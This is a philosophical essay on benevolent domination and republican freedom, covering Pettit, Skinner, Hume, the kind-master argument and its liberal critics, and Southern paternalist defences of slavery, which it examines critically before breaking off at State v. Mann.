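# Kind Masters and Freedom: Benevolent Domination in Republican Political Theory

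## What republicans mean by freedom and domination

In political philosophy, benevolent domination is the condition of a person who is under someone else's unchecked power but comes to no harm, because the holder of that power is kind, idle or principled. The standard example is the slave of an indulgent master. Republicans hold that such a person is not free. They take their name from the Roman republic, have no connection with the American party, and need not oppose monarchy. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, and Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought in London, have done most to revive the view. Their main opponents are liberals who hold that freedom depends on what other people actually do, so a person whom nobody obstructs is free, even if others could obstruct them. The same dispute arises over wives under older marriage law, employees, colonies and, lately, companies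 that build powerful AI systems and promise to use them well.

### The Roman contrast and its revival

Roman law divided people into the free and the enslaved, and republicans take their idea of freedom from that division. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on the will of a master, the *dominus*. A free person, or *liber*, could choose as they wished across a standard range of matters, with the law's protection and regardless of what anyone else wanted. A slave was still a slave even if his master let him do as he pleased.

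Skinner told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Quentin Skinner on Liberty*, that before asking whether anyone is restraining you, you should ask whether anyone could do so at will and with impunity. If someone could, then whatever you do reflects their permission as well as your own wishes. He does not regard all dependence as servitude. We all rely on the goodwill of our friends and remain free, because they have no uncontrolled power over us.

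His favourite illustration is a seventeenth-century quarrel between Thomas Hobbes and James Harrington. Hobbes remarked in *Leviathan* (1651) that the city of Lucca had the word *libertas* written on its turrets, yet a citizen there had no more liberty than a subject in Constantinople, since both had to obey laws. Harrington, a republican, thought this absurd. In Constantinople the sultan's will was the law, so a subject kept his lands and his life only as long as the sultan allowed. Republicans like Harrington's point because it holds even if the sultan is mild and never takes either.

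Skinner also tries to explain how this idea lost its hold. His *Liberty as Independence* (2025), which the historian Samuel Moyn (2025) reviewed in *Free From What?*, traces the idea through John Locke, the Whigs, Richard Price and Mary Wollstonecraft. It argues that the rival view, freedom as the absence of interference, became dominant in under twenty years, between the late 1770s and the 1790s. Skinner doubts that the growth of commerce explains so sudden a change, because the rival view is much older than commercial society. He offers a political explanation instead, that the rival view allowed opponents of popular government to deny people a share in power while still promising to leave their persons and property alone. On that view, an enlightened despot might protect liberty better than an assembly.

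Moyn admires the book but sides with the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought that liberals fully embraced freedom as the absence of restraint only in the later nineteenth century. He also complains that Skinner never says what independence is for, and that the proud independent men of antiquity relied on the women and slaves they controlled. This last objection is stronger against the history than against the idea, since Pettit's version requires the same independence for everybody. Knowing exactly when liberals adopted their definition would not settle which definition is better, because a view can win for bad political reasons and still be correct.

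### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

Pettit gave the view its modern name, freedom as non-domination, in *Republicanism* (1997). He holds that one agent dominates another when the first has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the second is in a position to make. One agent can therefore dominate another without ever interfering. For Pettit, power stops being arbitrary when something forces its holder to track the interests and ideas of the people it affects.

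Republicans care more about whether a powerful person is forced to track others' interests than about whether he does. If two landlords both mend the roof promptly, one because he is a decent man and the other because his tenant can take him to court, both tenants stay dry, but only the second tenant's landlord is forced to track her interests.

In ordinary English, though, "arbitrary" suggests caprice, so a reader could conclude that a steady, reasonable, well-meaning master has no arbitrary power. The 1997 wording also doesn't specify who must do the forcing. If a distant ministry forces a guardian to serve his ward's interests, the guardian's power is arguably no longer arbitrary, even though the ward has no say in the arrangement. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit therefore wrote of "uncontrolled" interference. Under the newer test, as Simpson (2017) sets it out in *The Impossibility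 of Republican Freedom*, your power over my choice leaves me undominated only if you can use it solely on terms that I impose and in a direction that I have the influence to determine.

Pettit illustrates this with a drinks cabinet. Wanting to drink less, I give you the key and make you promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after I ask. If you then make me wait, you interfere with my choice, but on my instructions, so you do not dominate me. If you instead hold the key back because I annoy you, or because you think sobriety would do me good, you dominate me, even though the second motive is kind. Pettit writes, "Freedom requires independency of the will of others, even the goodwill of others."

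He goes further. Even a sincere belief that interfering would be wrong does not end the believer's domination, since people act against their principles out of weakness or malice. It takes an external check, one that removes the option of interfering, attaches a cost to it, or puts it out of mind altogether. Simpson sees why Pettit cannot relax this demand. If a master's conscience were check enough, the slave of a conscientious master would be free, and the example that launched the theory would collapse. (Simpson himself thinks the demand so strict that nobody living in society could meet it.)

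By 2026 Pettit is using the word "arbitrary" again, and a footnote defines it as "unchecked". He distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which nobody checks, from a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a licence to behave badly. The first phrase describes a structure and implies no judgement of conduct. Other theorists include such a judgement in their idea of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018) lists injustice as a feature that most theorists attribute to domination, but notes that they dispute whether it belongs in the definition.

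The same entry describes an old distinction between *dominium*, domination by private parties, and *imperium*, domination by the state. Pettit thinks a state can tax and punish without dominating, provided its citizens control it.

### What counts as interference

Pettit's 2026 paper has the fullest list of the ways one agent can interfere in another's choice. The agent can remove an option, by force or by keeping it off the agenda; replace it, typically by attaching a penalty; misrepresent it, through deception or manipulation; or credibly threaten any of these. Attaching a penalty counts as replacing an option because whether two options are the same depends on whether the difference between them matters to people. Speaking your mind and losing your job for it is a different option from speaking your mind without penalty, because the loss matters to you. Sending a letter to the newspaper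 and sending an email are the same option if the difference matters to nobody.

Offers are harder to classify. Pettit (2024) argues in a handbook chapter, *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, that a reward you can refuse adds an option and leaves the others available, but a benefit you cannot refuse reduces your freedom just as a penalty would, however welcome it is.

Domination is then subjection to another agent's power to do these things more or less at will. A person can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who learns years later that a neighbour could have ruined them at any moment learns that they were less free than they had thought. The stronger party, however, must know that it has the means to interfere, because otherwise it cannot, strictly speaking, choose to use them and so lacks the power.

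### The liberal rival

In an everyday example from Pettit, an employer can sack anyone who speaks out for or against the government. At election time he lets his staff say what they like, and one of them writes to the newspaper. The main theories of freedom disagree about whether she writes freely.

Hobbes would say yes, even if the employer had threatened her. He thinks you lose your freedom only when an external obstacle stops you from doing what you want, and a threat just changes what you want. In his example, a man who throws his cargo overboard to save the ship does it "very willingly". Our employee would be unfree only if someone physically kept her from sending the letter. If she did not want to send it, even a locked door would not make her unfree.

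Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth century's best-known defender of freedom as non-interference, saw a flaw in tying freedom to preference. If a prisoner is unfree only because he wants to leave, he can free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin therefore required every door to be open, including those a person does not intend to use. He also counted more things as obstruction than Hobbes did. An employer who threatened dismissal would have interfered with the letter-writer, and with a colleague who never meant to write. But this employer threatened nobody, so by Berlin's standard the staff are free, at least while the indulgence lasts. Simpson's version of the liberal position is a little stricter, because it also treats a choice as unfree when someone is likely to restrict it. On that version, a fickle employer would be a problem even before interfering, but a reliably tolerant one would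 not.

Pettit accepts Berlin's image of freedom as open doors, but he also asks whether anyone has the power to close them. If someone can shut any door at his own discretion, you pass through only because he lets you. Pettit calls this power standby control. The employee wrote what she wished, but only by her employer's permission, and republicans deny that permission is liberty. On the day she posted the letter, no one could have observed a difference between her and a colleague with secure tenure. They differ in what would happen if the employer changed his mind. Republicans therefore hold that a free person must be protected against interference even if others come to want to interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this "robustness requirement" as perhaps the central insight of the school.

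Pettit still calls actual non-interference a recognizable ideal, and he uses it to compare two regimes that do equally well or badly by the republican measure. A republican can therefore consistently prefer the gentler of two masters with the same legal power, because the slave lives better under him.

### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

Everyone is exposed to some unchecked power, such as a friend's power to refuse to lend you a book. Pettit uses the idea of basic liberties to distinguish this from the domination of a person, which he regards as objectionable beyond doubt. Basic liberties are the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society. For present-day societies he mentions managing your own affairs, communicating and associating with others, moving house, gaining access to material resources and entering contracts. The list would have been different in Rome. Everybody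 must be able to exercise each liberty at the same time, and the law has to specify it through statutes and the steady work of courts. A free person enjoys these choices with adequate security, equally with others. Pettit quotes Cicero, for whom liberty that "isn't equal throughout" was no liberty at all.

Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to judge how much security is adequate. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power of interference. Because the test asks for good reason, it does not depend on how brave someone is. A slave who defiantly stares down his owner still fails, since he has good reason to fear him, and a timid citizen passes even if she trembles before a neighbour who has no power to interfere with her. Someone who defers to a rich uncle because she wants his affection also passes,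 since his power to interfere in her life is not why she defers.

The test does not require complete legal insulation. Trivial penalties do not matter, and social norms can sometimes replace legal protection when the threat of ostracism is clearly enough to restrain a rich man. A powerful person's fear of his neighbours' opinion can therefore count as a check on him, but his conscience cannot, because he does not control his neighbours. Republicans have to accept this slightly odd result. Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory makes social inferiority the basic complaint, is among those who think republicans have misidentified what is wrong in such relationships.

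### Hume's gentle usage

David Hume described complete domination about as exactly as any republican has, but drew a different moral from it. In the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures who live among human beings but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, whatever we did to them. In Hume's view, we would be bound "by the laws of humanity" to give them "gentle usage", but we would owe them no justice. They could hold no property against "such arbitrary lords", since they would keep their possessions only by our permission. "Our compassion and kindness" would be "the only check" on our will.

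The conclusion follows from his account of the origin of justice. He argues that rules of property and promise-keeping exist because they are useful to people who can help and hurt one another. The rules would have no use between parties so unequal, because the stronger party suffers no inconvenience from doing as it likes.

Hume then turns to real cases, and says that this is plainly our situation with regard to animals. He says the superiority of Europeans over the Indians of America "tempted us to imagine" that we stood in the same position toward them, and led us to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, he adds, men have reduced women to a similar slavery and left them incapable of property, though women's address and charms commonly win them a share in society's rights. The economist Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's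 Vulnerablity Objection*, points out that the remark about the Indians implies that the Europeans were unjust as well as cruel, and that Hume never explains how his theory supports this. "Tempted us to imagine" does suggest that the Europeans had the facts wrong. The remark about women is stranger from a republican standpoint, because a right that depends on the holder's charm is held on the terms that republicans object to.

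Ivana Zagorac (2015) argues in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that gentle usage would not give enough protection. Hume's powerless creatures can suffer inhumanity but never injustice, so they have no claim to press. They must rely on a sentiment that in principle reaches everyone but in practice moves people mostly on behalf of family and friends, and Hume would not call a person vicious for stopping there. Sugden reads Hume more generously, relying mainly on the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. On this reading, a father's duty to care for his children is a duty of humanity, and Hume surely thought it as strict as the duty to repay a debt. The two kinds of duty differ in the feelings that produce them, but not necessarily in weight. Sugden adds that the law of Hume's Britain required every parish to relieve its destitute out of local property taxes, and that Hume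 may have seen this as humanity written into law.

Sugden is persuasive about how strict the obligations of the strong can be. But Zagorac worries about what happens when the strong ignore those obligations, and strictness does not help there. The parish example supports her view, since a pauper with a legal right to relief no longer depends on anyone's compassion alone.

The argument between Hume and the republicans mixes two questions that should be kept separate, whether the weaker party is free and whether the stronger party treats them justly. Pettit's definition concerns only the first. He holds that a hindrance can reduce freedom even when it is morally right and the person hindered is glad of it, so calling someone unfree does not accuse anyone of cruelty. Hume lets the balance of power decide the second question as well, which leaves the helpless with no claims of justice. A critic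 of both can say that a powerful person's good treatment of the helpless may be fully just, whether or not anything compels it. The two questions also need different evidence. Records of what the master, husband or government did bear on justice, while evidence about freedom must show what the other party could have done, and to whom they could have turned, if the treatment had changed.

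## The slave with a kind master: the argument and its critics

The slave of a kind master is the example republicans use to separate freedom from good treatment. They stipulate that the master treats her well, so that only his power is left to explain why she is unfree. Pettit set out the case in *Republicanism*, in passages that Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, collects. My master may happen to have a "kindly and non-interfering disposition", or I may be cunning or fawning enough to get away with doing as I like. In both cases I am still a slave. The argument runs:

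1. A master could leave his slave alone in every choice she makes.
2. She would still be unfree.
3. If freedom were the absence of interference, she would be free.
4. So freedom is not the absence of interference.

Republicans further conclude that freedom must be the absence of domination, since only the master's unchecked power remains to explain the slave's unfreedom.

Critics can dispute every line of this argument. Goldwater denies that a master could leave a slave alone in everything. Another critic might say that "slave" names a legal status, and that a person can lack the status of a free citizen and still be free to do a great deal. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of the liberal view, reject the third line because they think a proper measure of non-interference already reflects what the slave has lost. Niko Kolodny disputes the added conclusion because he thinks the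 slave's main complaint is that she ranks as her master's inferior.

### Could a master leave a slave alone in everything?

In Pettit's version of the case, the master never interferes and the slave does whatever she likes. Other writers more cautiously describe a master who interferes little or leaves many actions open. The more cautious version is no problem for liberals, because a slave whose master still decides where she lives is unfree in that respect on any theory. The argument therefore needs total restraint, which Goldwater doubts is possible. Suppose the slave wants to study, practise her own religion, denounce slavery in public, prevent the sale of her children, or leave. If her master refuses any of this, he interferes. If he agrees to all of it, including her leaving, she is no longer a slave. We can imagine a master who never refuses only by imagining a slave who never asks,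 but then we have confused her with the contented slave, who is no freer than Berlin's prisoner who learns to like prison.

Goldwater supports this with a broader idea of interference. Prison walls restrict a prisoner even when he sits still, and a law restricts you in the same way before anyone enforces it. Slave law therefore interferes with a slave at all times, whatever her owner permits, just as the law against murder still restricts someone whose crime boss permits him to kill. A liberal can therefore call every slave unfree without appealing to unused power.

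This objection seems right about slavery as a legal institution, but a republican can repair the example. There could be a master who would free his slave as soon as she asked, and a slave who has not asked because she does not know he would agree. She is still his property, though he would refuse her nothing. To remove the law's own interference as well, we would have to remove the other rules of slavery, until her position was much like that of the letter-writer whose employer could sack her for her opinions but never does. It is easy to believe that nobody interferes with the letter-writer, but much harder to be certain that she is unfree. The argument therefore relies on real slavery for the certainty that the slave is unfree, and on a milder case for the absence of interference. This weakens the argument but does not show that its conclusion is false.

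How near real masters came to such indulgence is a question for historians of slavery, and the philosophers mostly set it aside.

### Probability and combined options

Carter and Kramer grant that a master might never interfere, but they deny that his slave would then be free on a liberal measure. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, explains that they measure a person's overall freedom, which covers future actions as well as present ones. She is either free or unfree to do something now, but her freedom to do it next month is a matter of probability, because someone may interfere before then.

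Carter claims that, as a matter of empirical fact and other things equal, people under the power of a master who can interfere whenever he likes are more likely to be constrained than they would be without it. The slave of a kind master therefore loses some freedom, in proportion to the chance that the master's kindness fails.

Kramer's contribution concerns options in combination. A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep your money and free to keep your life, but he takes away the option of keeping both. A slave may be in a similar position without any threat. Say that she can speak her mind, learn to read, and keep her place in the household, and that her master would answer either of the first two by sending her to the fields. Each of the three is open to her taken singly. A free neighbour, however, can choose any of the eight combinations of doing and not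 doing these things, and the slave can choose only five, because she cannot keep her place along with speaking out, with reading, or with both. Kramer can therefore count the need for deference as a loss of liberty in the ordinary liberal sense. (How far people under such power really do hold their tongues is an empirical matter, on which workers whom an employer can dismiss at will provide some evidence.)

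With this reply, Carter and Kramer concede that the slave's unfreedom is contingent, since it depends on how likely her master is to interfere. As Goldwater notes, they accept that the link between democracy and freedom is contingent in the same way.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on the concession. Two people each have 100 equally important options over a year. One is a slave whose master is reliably kind, with a 1 per cent chance that he turns on her this year and closes all 100. The other is a legally free resident of a high-crime district. She has a 20 per cent chance of being robbed or assaulted, which would close ten of her options, such as going out at night or spending her savings.

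The slave has a 1 per cent chance of losing all 100 options, an expected loss of one. The resident has a 20 per cent chance of losing ten, an expected loss of two. On a measure that counts expected options, the slave keeps 99 and the resident 98, so the slave is slightly freer. The resident is freer only if the chance that the master turns unkind exceeds 2 per cent.

Kramer's combined options can reverse this. Suppose the slave would lose her master's favour by taking any of five of her 100 options. If we count only the options she can take without penalty, she has 95, or about 94 after allowing for the 1 per cent risk. But if the master's tolerance is unconditional, none of her options carries a penalty and she has 99 again.

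The probability reply is also stronger over a longer period. Robbery victims usually recover, but a master who turns cruel may stay cruel. If his cruelty would be permanent, a 1 per cent annual risk accumulates to about 33 per cent over forty years, and the slave can expect an average of only about 82 open options a year, against the resident's 98. To match the resident, the slave would need a master about ten times as reliable, with a risk near one in a thousand each year. Still, we can imagine a master who is that reliable or more so, and on Carter's measure the slave of a more reliable master is freer than the resident.

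A liberal who counts only actual interference must wait and see. If neither misfortune happens, the two women were equally free.

Republicans hold that the slave is unfree however small the risk of interference, because her master can close every option at will and with impunity. They would not call the resident of a dangerous neighborhood secure either. If a gang controls her street and the police never come, the gang dominates her, and she fails the eyeball test. If the danger comes from scattered criminals whom the law tries to punish, she has a complaint against a state that protects her badly, and she can press it through the courts, the newspapers and elections. The slave has no one above her master to complain to. A republican can therefore rank this resident as freer than the slave, even if the resident loses more options every year.

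Michael Harbour, whose cases Boccacci reports, also uses the example of a slave to challenge the liberals. He imagines a slave whose master rarely asks for her services and lets her use his ample resources. She has no trade, so if she were freed she would be destitute, and other people would interfere with her constantly. Carter compares the slave with the same woman under no master, other things equal, but emancipation would change other things too. On the liberal measure, she may have more freedom as a slave. Boccacci thinks liberals have to accept such results.

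### The doorkeeper

Pettit's argument from Berlin is meant to show that open doors are not enough for freedom. Berlin rejected the idea that a prisoner could become free by giving up his desire to leave. Pettit compares this prisoner with a person whose doors are all open but have a doorkeeper. If open doors were enough, she could make herself free by flattering the doorkeeper. Much like the prisoner, she would be adapting to someone else's control and leaving that control in place. Anyone who rejects the prisoner's route to freedom should therefore reject hers too, and require that there be no doorkeeper.

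The parallel between the prisoner and the slave is imperfect, because a prisoner who learns to like his cell gains no new options, while a slave who charms her master can go to market today when she could not yesterday. Kramer can also count the restriction this places on her, since she can go to market only if she is never insolent. The argument does show that nobody can gain independence by ingratiation. But whether the slave has gained some freedom depends on whether we already think freedom requires independence, which is the point at issue.

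Boudewijn de Bruin, whom Boccacci quotes, imagines a doorkeeper named Tania. Sue can reach her apartment only by lift, and Tania stands in front of the button. Tania is strong enough to block Sue, and no law restrains her because the country is in anarchy, but she steps aside whenever Sue approaches. In a second world there is no Tania. A republican has to say that Sue is freer in the second world, but a liberal can find nothing she can do there that she cannot do in the first. The liberal is clearly right about this if Tania is certain to step aside forever, though hardly anyone who met Tania would believe that.

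Christian List and Laura Valentini have proposed "freedom as independence", a position between the two camps. They agree with republicans that freedom must survive a change of mind by the powerful, but they also follow liberals in counting even just and well-controlled laws as constraints. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) reject this compromise in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*. One difficulty with it is that any authority strong enough to restrain every Tania could also restrain Sue, and List and Valentini cannot excuse that authority, as Pettit can, by pointing out that Sue and her fellow citizens control it.

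### How much her freedom is worth

Boccacci wants to keep the liberal definition of freedom and still account for the doorkeeper's case. He proposes that domination may leave the amount of a slave's freedom unchanged while making that freedom worth less to her.

Part of his case concerns planning. A slave plans to have lunch in one of two slots in her day and coffee in the other. Lunch is worth 5 to her in the early slot and 10 in the late one; coffee is worth 7 early and 15 late. Lunch followed by coffee gives her 20, and coffee followed by lunch gives her 17. But her master may call her away before the late slot. If she thinks the chance of his leaving her alone is below 40 per cent, she should have coffee first, because missing a late coffee would be a bigger loss than missing a late lunch. If she guesses 30 per cent and he never calls, she ends the day with 17 instead of 20, even though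 nobody has interfered with her.

Boccacci adds that people value their freedom partly because it makes them citizens in good standing and supports their self-respect. A slave who holds the same liberties by permission gets neither benefit. If a free person is offered oranges and strawberries as well as apples and pears, she may value the longer menu even if she still picks the apple, because the choice is more fully her own doing. A slave offered the longer menu mainly learns that her master is in a generous mood, so the wider choice can lose its attraction.

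This explains much of what is wrong with the slave's position, but some parts of the explanation are stronger than others. Boccacci acknowledges that her difficulty in planning fades as she learns to predict a steady master, so a reliably kind master inflicts little of that loss. Her lack of citizen status remains, but Boccacci describes citizen status as incompatible with being under arbitrary power, so he has accepted the republican complaint and treated it as a matter of the worth of freedom instead of its amount. He also charges republicans with treating everyone under domination as equally unfree. That is too strong, since Pettit writes that any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom in some measure, which allows for degrees of unfreedom.

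### Power and mere possibility

Kolodny's objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023) would count against Pettit and, to some extent, Boccacci. He describes republicans as holding that if another person's will can encroach on you, you are dominated, however firmly that person is disposed to restrain it. He calls this "possibilism" and finds the complaint strange, because when a man treats you well, it comes down to the existence of some counterfactual world in which he does not. Kolodny would rather object to things that happen in the actual world.

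He then combines this with a second republican commitment, that any will can dominate, whether it belongs to a person, a company or a crowd. Your neighbours could always band together against you. If the mere possibility of their doing so is enough for domination, they already dominate you, as does every other group that might form, and nobody has ever been free. Philosophers now call such results "cheap domination", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The worry is that if domination is an unavoidable part of social life, it makes little sense to treat it as an injustice.

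Pettit answered in 2026 by separating two senses of "possible". It is possible *for* a master to interfere with his slave, because he is present, has the means, and needs only to decide. It is merely possible *that* your neighbours will one day form a group able to do the same to you. The master already has power over someone, whereas the neighbours have only some chance of acquiring it. Both prospects deserve worry in proportion to their likelihood, but the slave has a further reason for concern because she is actually under someone's power, however unlikely he is to use it. That power is a feature of the actual world, much as a wrestler is still strong while he is asleep. Pettit adds that Kolodny concedes nearly as much in another passage, where he says that my power over you includes what I can do as well as what I do.

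Pettit adds that a group dominates only if its members know they can count on one another. Suppose you enter a café full of hostile racists. They dominate you if each knows that the others would back him up if he told you to get out, but not if they are equally hostile and have no idea what the others think. Frank Lovett, another republican, speaks of a "latent team", which has already solved the problem of acting together or is about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant looking for a toilet, and can expect diners and staff to unite against him, with a professor whose students would all like him to leave but have no reason to think anyone would join them in charging the lectern.

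Pettit's rule that a person dominates another only if he knows he can interfere seems a good answer to the charge that domination is everywhere. (Pettit uses related ideas against Simpson's objection that a people able to check its government could dominate any citizen.) Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly an external check on power, and that it usually ends. Pettit accepts that it usually ends, and says this shows only that domination is likely to follow. But the rule has an awkward consequence for a slave whose new owner has inherited her and has not yet opened the lawyer's letter. He does not dominate her, because he does not know that he can interfere. Until he opens the letter, she faces only a likelihood of domination by him, and a liberal such as Carter would describe her position in much the same terms.

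Pettit's distinction also does not help with a case of Kramer's. Kramer imagines a giant, far stronger and cleverer than her fellow villagers, who hates the idea of interfering with anyone and moves to distant hills to avoid them. He thinks it absurd to call the villagers unfree. But the giant exists, knows her strength and could use it today, so on Pettit's distinction she belongs with the slave's master, not with the neighbours who might combine.

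On Dorothea Gädeke's structural theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, one person's power over another is domination only against a background of laws, norms and beliefs that authorise it. The slave-owner therefore dominates, because his society backs him, but the giant, who has only her muscles, does not. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that some of Kolodny's objections lose their force if republicans adopt this theory, because domination then depends neither on mere possibilities nor on the idea that any will can dominate. But the theory has hard cases of its own. A kidnapper who keeps someone in a cellar, with the law and public opinion wholly against him, would seem not to dominate his captive. Pettit would reject that conclusion, since he thinks even a mugger can dominate for as long as his opportunity lasts.

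### Inferiority as the complaint

Kolodny offers his own diagnosis of the wrong, which he calls subordination. He thinks that every person has a claim against ranking as another's inferior in a social hierarchy, and that slavery and caste are the extreme violations of this claim. Pettit's paper, largely a reply to Kolodny, sets out the conditions for subordination.

Subordination requires an inequality of power. The stronger party may be able to interfere with the weaker, have more influence over third parties, or command more respect and service for no good reason. The inequality must also affect how the two people relate, in at least one of three ways. The stronger party may exercise the power. He may endorse it, for example by welcoming it, accepting gifts meant to placate him, or wanting others to think more highly of him because of it. Or the weaker party may submit, by fearing the power,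 feeling grateful for its restraint, or acting as if she did. Kolodny regards the relationship as less bad, or not bad at all, if it is brief, limited in scope, easy to escape, or part of a deeper equality. Because rank holds between persons, he thinks that no company or state can subordinate anyone, although its officials can.

Kolodny's account fits the kind master well. The master has never struck his slave, and her gratitude for this is one of the marks of her subordination. Kolodny can therefore explain why a master's indulgence might leave the relationship just as objectionable, or even make it more humiliating, without appealing to anything the master could have done to her.

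Pettit objects that a master's goodwill could then end the slave's subordination without any change in the law. The subordination would disappear if the master neither exercised nor endorsed his power, or if the slave refused to submit. Worse, a slave who remained afraid would share the blame for her own subordination.

This is not quite right on Pettit's own summary, because any one of the three ways is enough to produce subordination. A master who privately renounces his power still subordinates a slave who is afraid of him, and a defiant slave is still subordinate to a master who enjoys his position. Both would have to change, and a law that allows him to sell her makes it hard for her to stop being afraid. Kolodny could add that the rest of free society would still look down on her. Even so, Kolodny's theory allows master and slave to settle the complaint between them while he keeps the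 title to her, and it is hard to believe that this would satisfy her claim against him.

Cases in which a slave does not know her status also favour the republicans. Suppose a woman believes that her late owner freed her. The papers are void, and the owner's son knows this, but he is ashamed of his claim to her and never mentions it. She rents a room, earns wages and defers to nobody. Kolodny can find no subordination between her and the son, and a liberal finds only a small risk. Pettit would say that she was in the son's power all along. If she found the papers years later, she would probably agree, and she would complain about what he could have done to her, since he had never treated her as an inferior.

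Kolodny also needs to explain why rank matters so much. He suggests that our distaste for inferiority descends from the pecking orders of other social animals, transformed by symbols and self-consciousness. That may explain this distaste without justifying it. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, asks whether Kolodny adequately explains why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves.

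### What survives

Jake Zuehl, in a line Pettit quotes, says that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". Even if we stipulate that a slave's master is not cruel, she still lacks legal rights, ranks below everyone else, faces some risk, and lives under another's will. Carter, Boccacci, Kolodny and Pettit can each explain why her condition is bad by pointing to a different item on this list, so our confidence that it is bad does not show whose theory is right.

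Ordinary judgement about prisoners also counts against republicans. Pettit wrote in 1997 that imprisonment need not take away someone's freedom, and Skinner has said that citizens who break the law keep their standing as free people in jail. Goldwater replies that a prisoner is as clearly unfree as a slave, and that a theorist who relies on ordinary judgement about slaves should also respect it about prisoners. The most natural response is to accept that "free" can describe either a person's options or their standing as a citizen. A prisoner in a well-governed republic has few options but keeps that standing, while the slave of a kind master may have many options but lacks it. Liberals measure options fairly well, and the example doesn't show that they should stop doing so.

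The kind-master argument makes a good case that a person under another's unchecked power has a complaint that does not shrink as the chance of harm shrinks, but it does not prove that freedom *is* the absence of domination. Many of the critics come close to granting the narrower claim. Boccacci calls the loss one of quality, and Kolodny allows that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable, though he thinks inferiority is the more serious wrong. The case of the giant in the hills suggests a limit, because the complaint looks weak where no law or custom backs the power and its holder has left. The complaint is strong inside an institution such as slavery, where the master's goodwill lowers the slave's risk and may widen her choices but leaves her in his power.

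The difference matters in practice for Harbour's slave, who would be destitute if her master let her go. A liberal who only counts options has some reason to leave her enslaved. Pettit thinks the state owes people both legal protection for their basic liberties and the resources to exercise them, partly so that nobody can take advantage of their need. He would free her and also ensure that she had an income. A liberal can support the income because it gives her more options, but once she has it, his reason for also ending the master's ownership depends on how likely the master is to use his power over her.

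## Slavery defended as care in the American South

In *On Master and Slave*, his forty-seventh letter to Lucilius, the Roman philosopher Seneca urges masters to talk with their slaves, dine with some of them, and scold them instead of whipping them. He argues that anyone can fall into slavery through bad luck, and that slaves become enemies only when their owners make them so. He imagines critics accusing him of offering slaves the liberty-cap, which freed slaves wore, and denies it. He wants masters to earn respect instead of fear, but to remain masters. Seneca owned slaves himself, and his advice gives slaves no recourse if their masters ignore it.

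Eighteen centuries later, slaveholders in the American South defended slavery by pointing to the kindness of masters. Southerners had often excused slavery as a necessary evil, but by the 1840s many were calling it a positive good, for the slaves as well as everyone else. Historians call this defence paternalism because it compares the master to a father.

### The paternalist case

George Fitzhugh argues in *Sociology for the South* (1854) that an employer's good character does not protect the poor. A rich man, "however good he may be", hires whoever will work for the least money. The poor underbid one another for his jobs, and nobody has to keep them when they are old or sick. A master, he says, provides for his slaves from infancy to old age, according to their wants and not their labour, and may lose a sick slave if he stints him. Fitzhugh calls a Southern farm the ideal of communism,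 and he holds that people can feel affection for each other only when one depends on the other. Many defenders of slavery found him eccentric, and, as Encyclopedia.com's *Sociology for the South* notes, the editor of their standard anthology of 1860 left him out.

James Henry Hammond, a South Carolina planter and former governor, was closer to the mainstream. In *Slavery in the Light of Political Science*, a long public letter he wrote in 1845 to the English abolitionist Thomas Clarkson, he argues more carefully that owners' self-interest protects slaves. Clarkson had once persuaded Prime Minister William Pitt that self-interest did not protect Africans on the slave ships. Hammond replies that Pitt should have distinguished temporary owners from permanent ones. A shipper owns people for a few weeks, but a planter needs them healthy for decades and wants them to raise children. Hammond points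 out that the slave population, without any immigration, was growing about as fast as the white one, and contrasts this with the misery that Parliament's own commissioners had found among English labourers.

Hammond also denies that the master's power is "irresponsible", the abolitionists' word for power that answers to nobody. He says the master answers to God, the opinion of the world, neighbours who despise a cruel owner, and laws that forbid him to kill, maim, overwork or starve a slave. He admits that slaveholders sometimes fail to restrain their passions, but argues that husbands and parents do too, and nobody proposes to abolish the family.

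The point about interest has some merit, because an owner had a reason to keep a slave alive that an English mill-owner lacked, and the growth of the slave population suggests that most slaves had enough to eat. The comparison with the English poor is weaker, since their misery is a reason to help them, and people can receive poor relief without being owned. Fitzhugh adds the premise that half of mankind are "grown-up children" who cannot manage freedom, and Hammond relies on a low opinion of Africans. Without a premise of this kind, the paternalist has shown only that the weak need support.

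Hammond's letter also contains evidence against him. He says that if he could hire labour on English terms, he would give up his slaves "without a word", provided they could be "properly disposed of", so his care for them depended on the price of labour. He also says that abolitionist agitation had forced slaveholders to curtail privileges, forbid reading and "draw the rein tighter and tighter". By his own account, the slaves had done nothing to deserve this and lost privileges because people in England and Boston had written pamphlets. As for the laws that restrain masters, he boasts that plantations do without public courts, and that owners themselves "try, decide, and execute the sentences" in thousands of cases.

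### State v. Mann

In *State v. Mann* (1829), the Supreme Court of North Carolina considered how far the law should restrain a master. John Mann had hired Lydia, a slave who belonged to Elizabeth Jones, for a year. Lydia committed a small offence, and Mann set about punishing her. She ran off, and when she did not stop at his call, he shot and wounded her. The trial judge told the jury to convict Mann if they thought the punishment cruel and disproportionate, because a hirer had only a limited property right in the slave. The jury convicted him, and he appealed.

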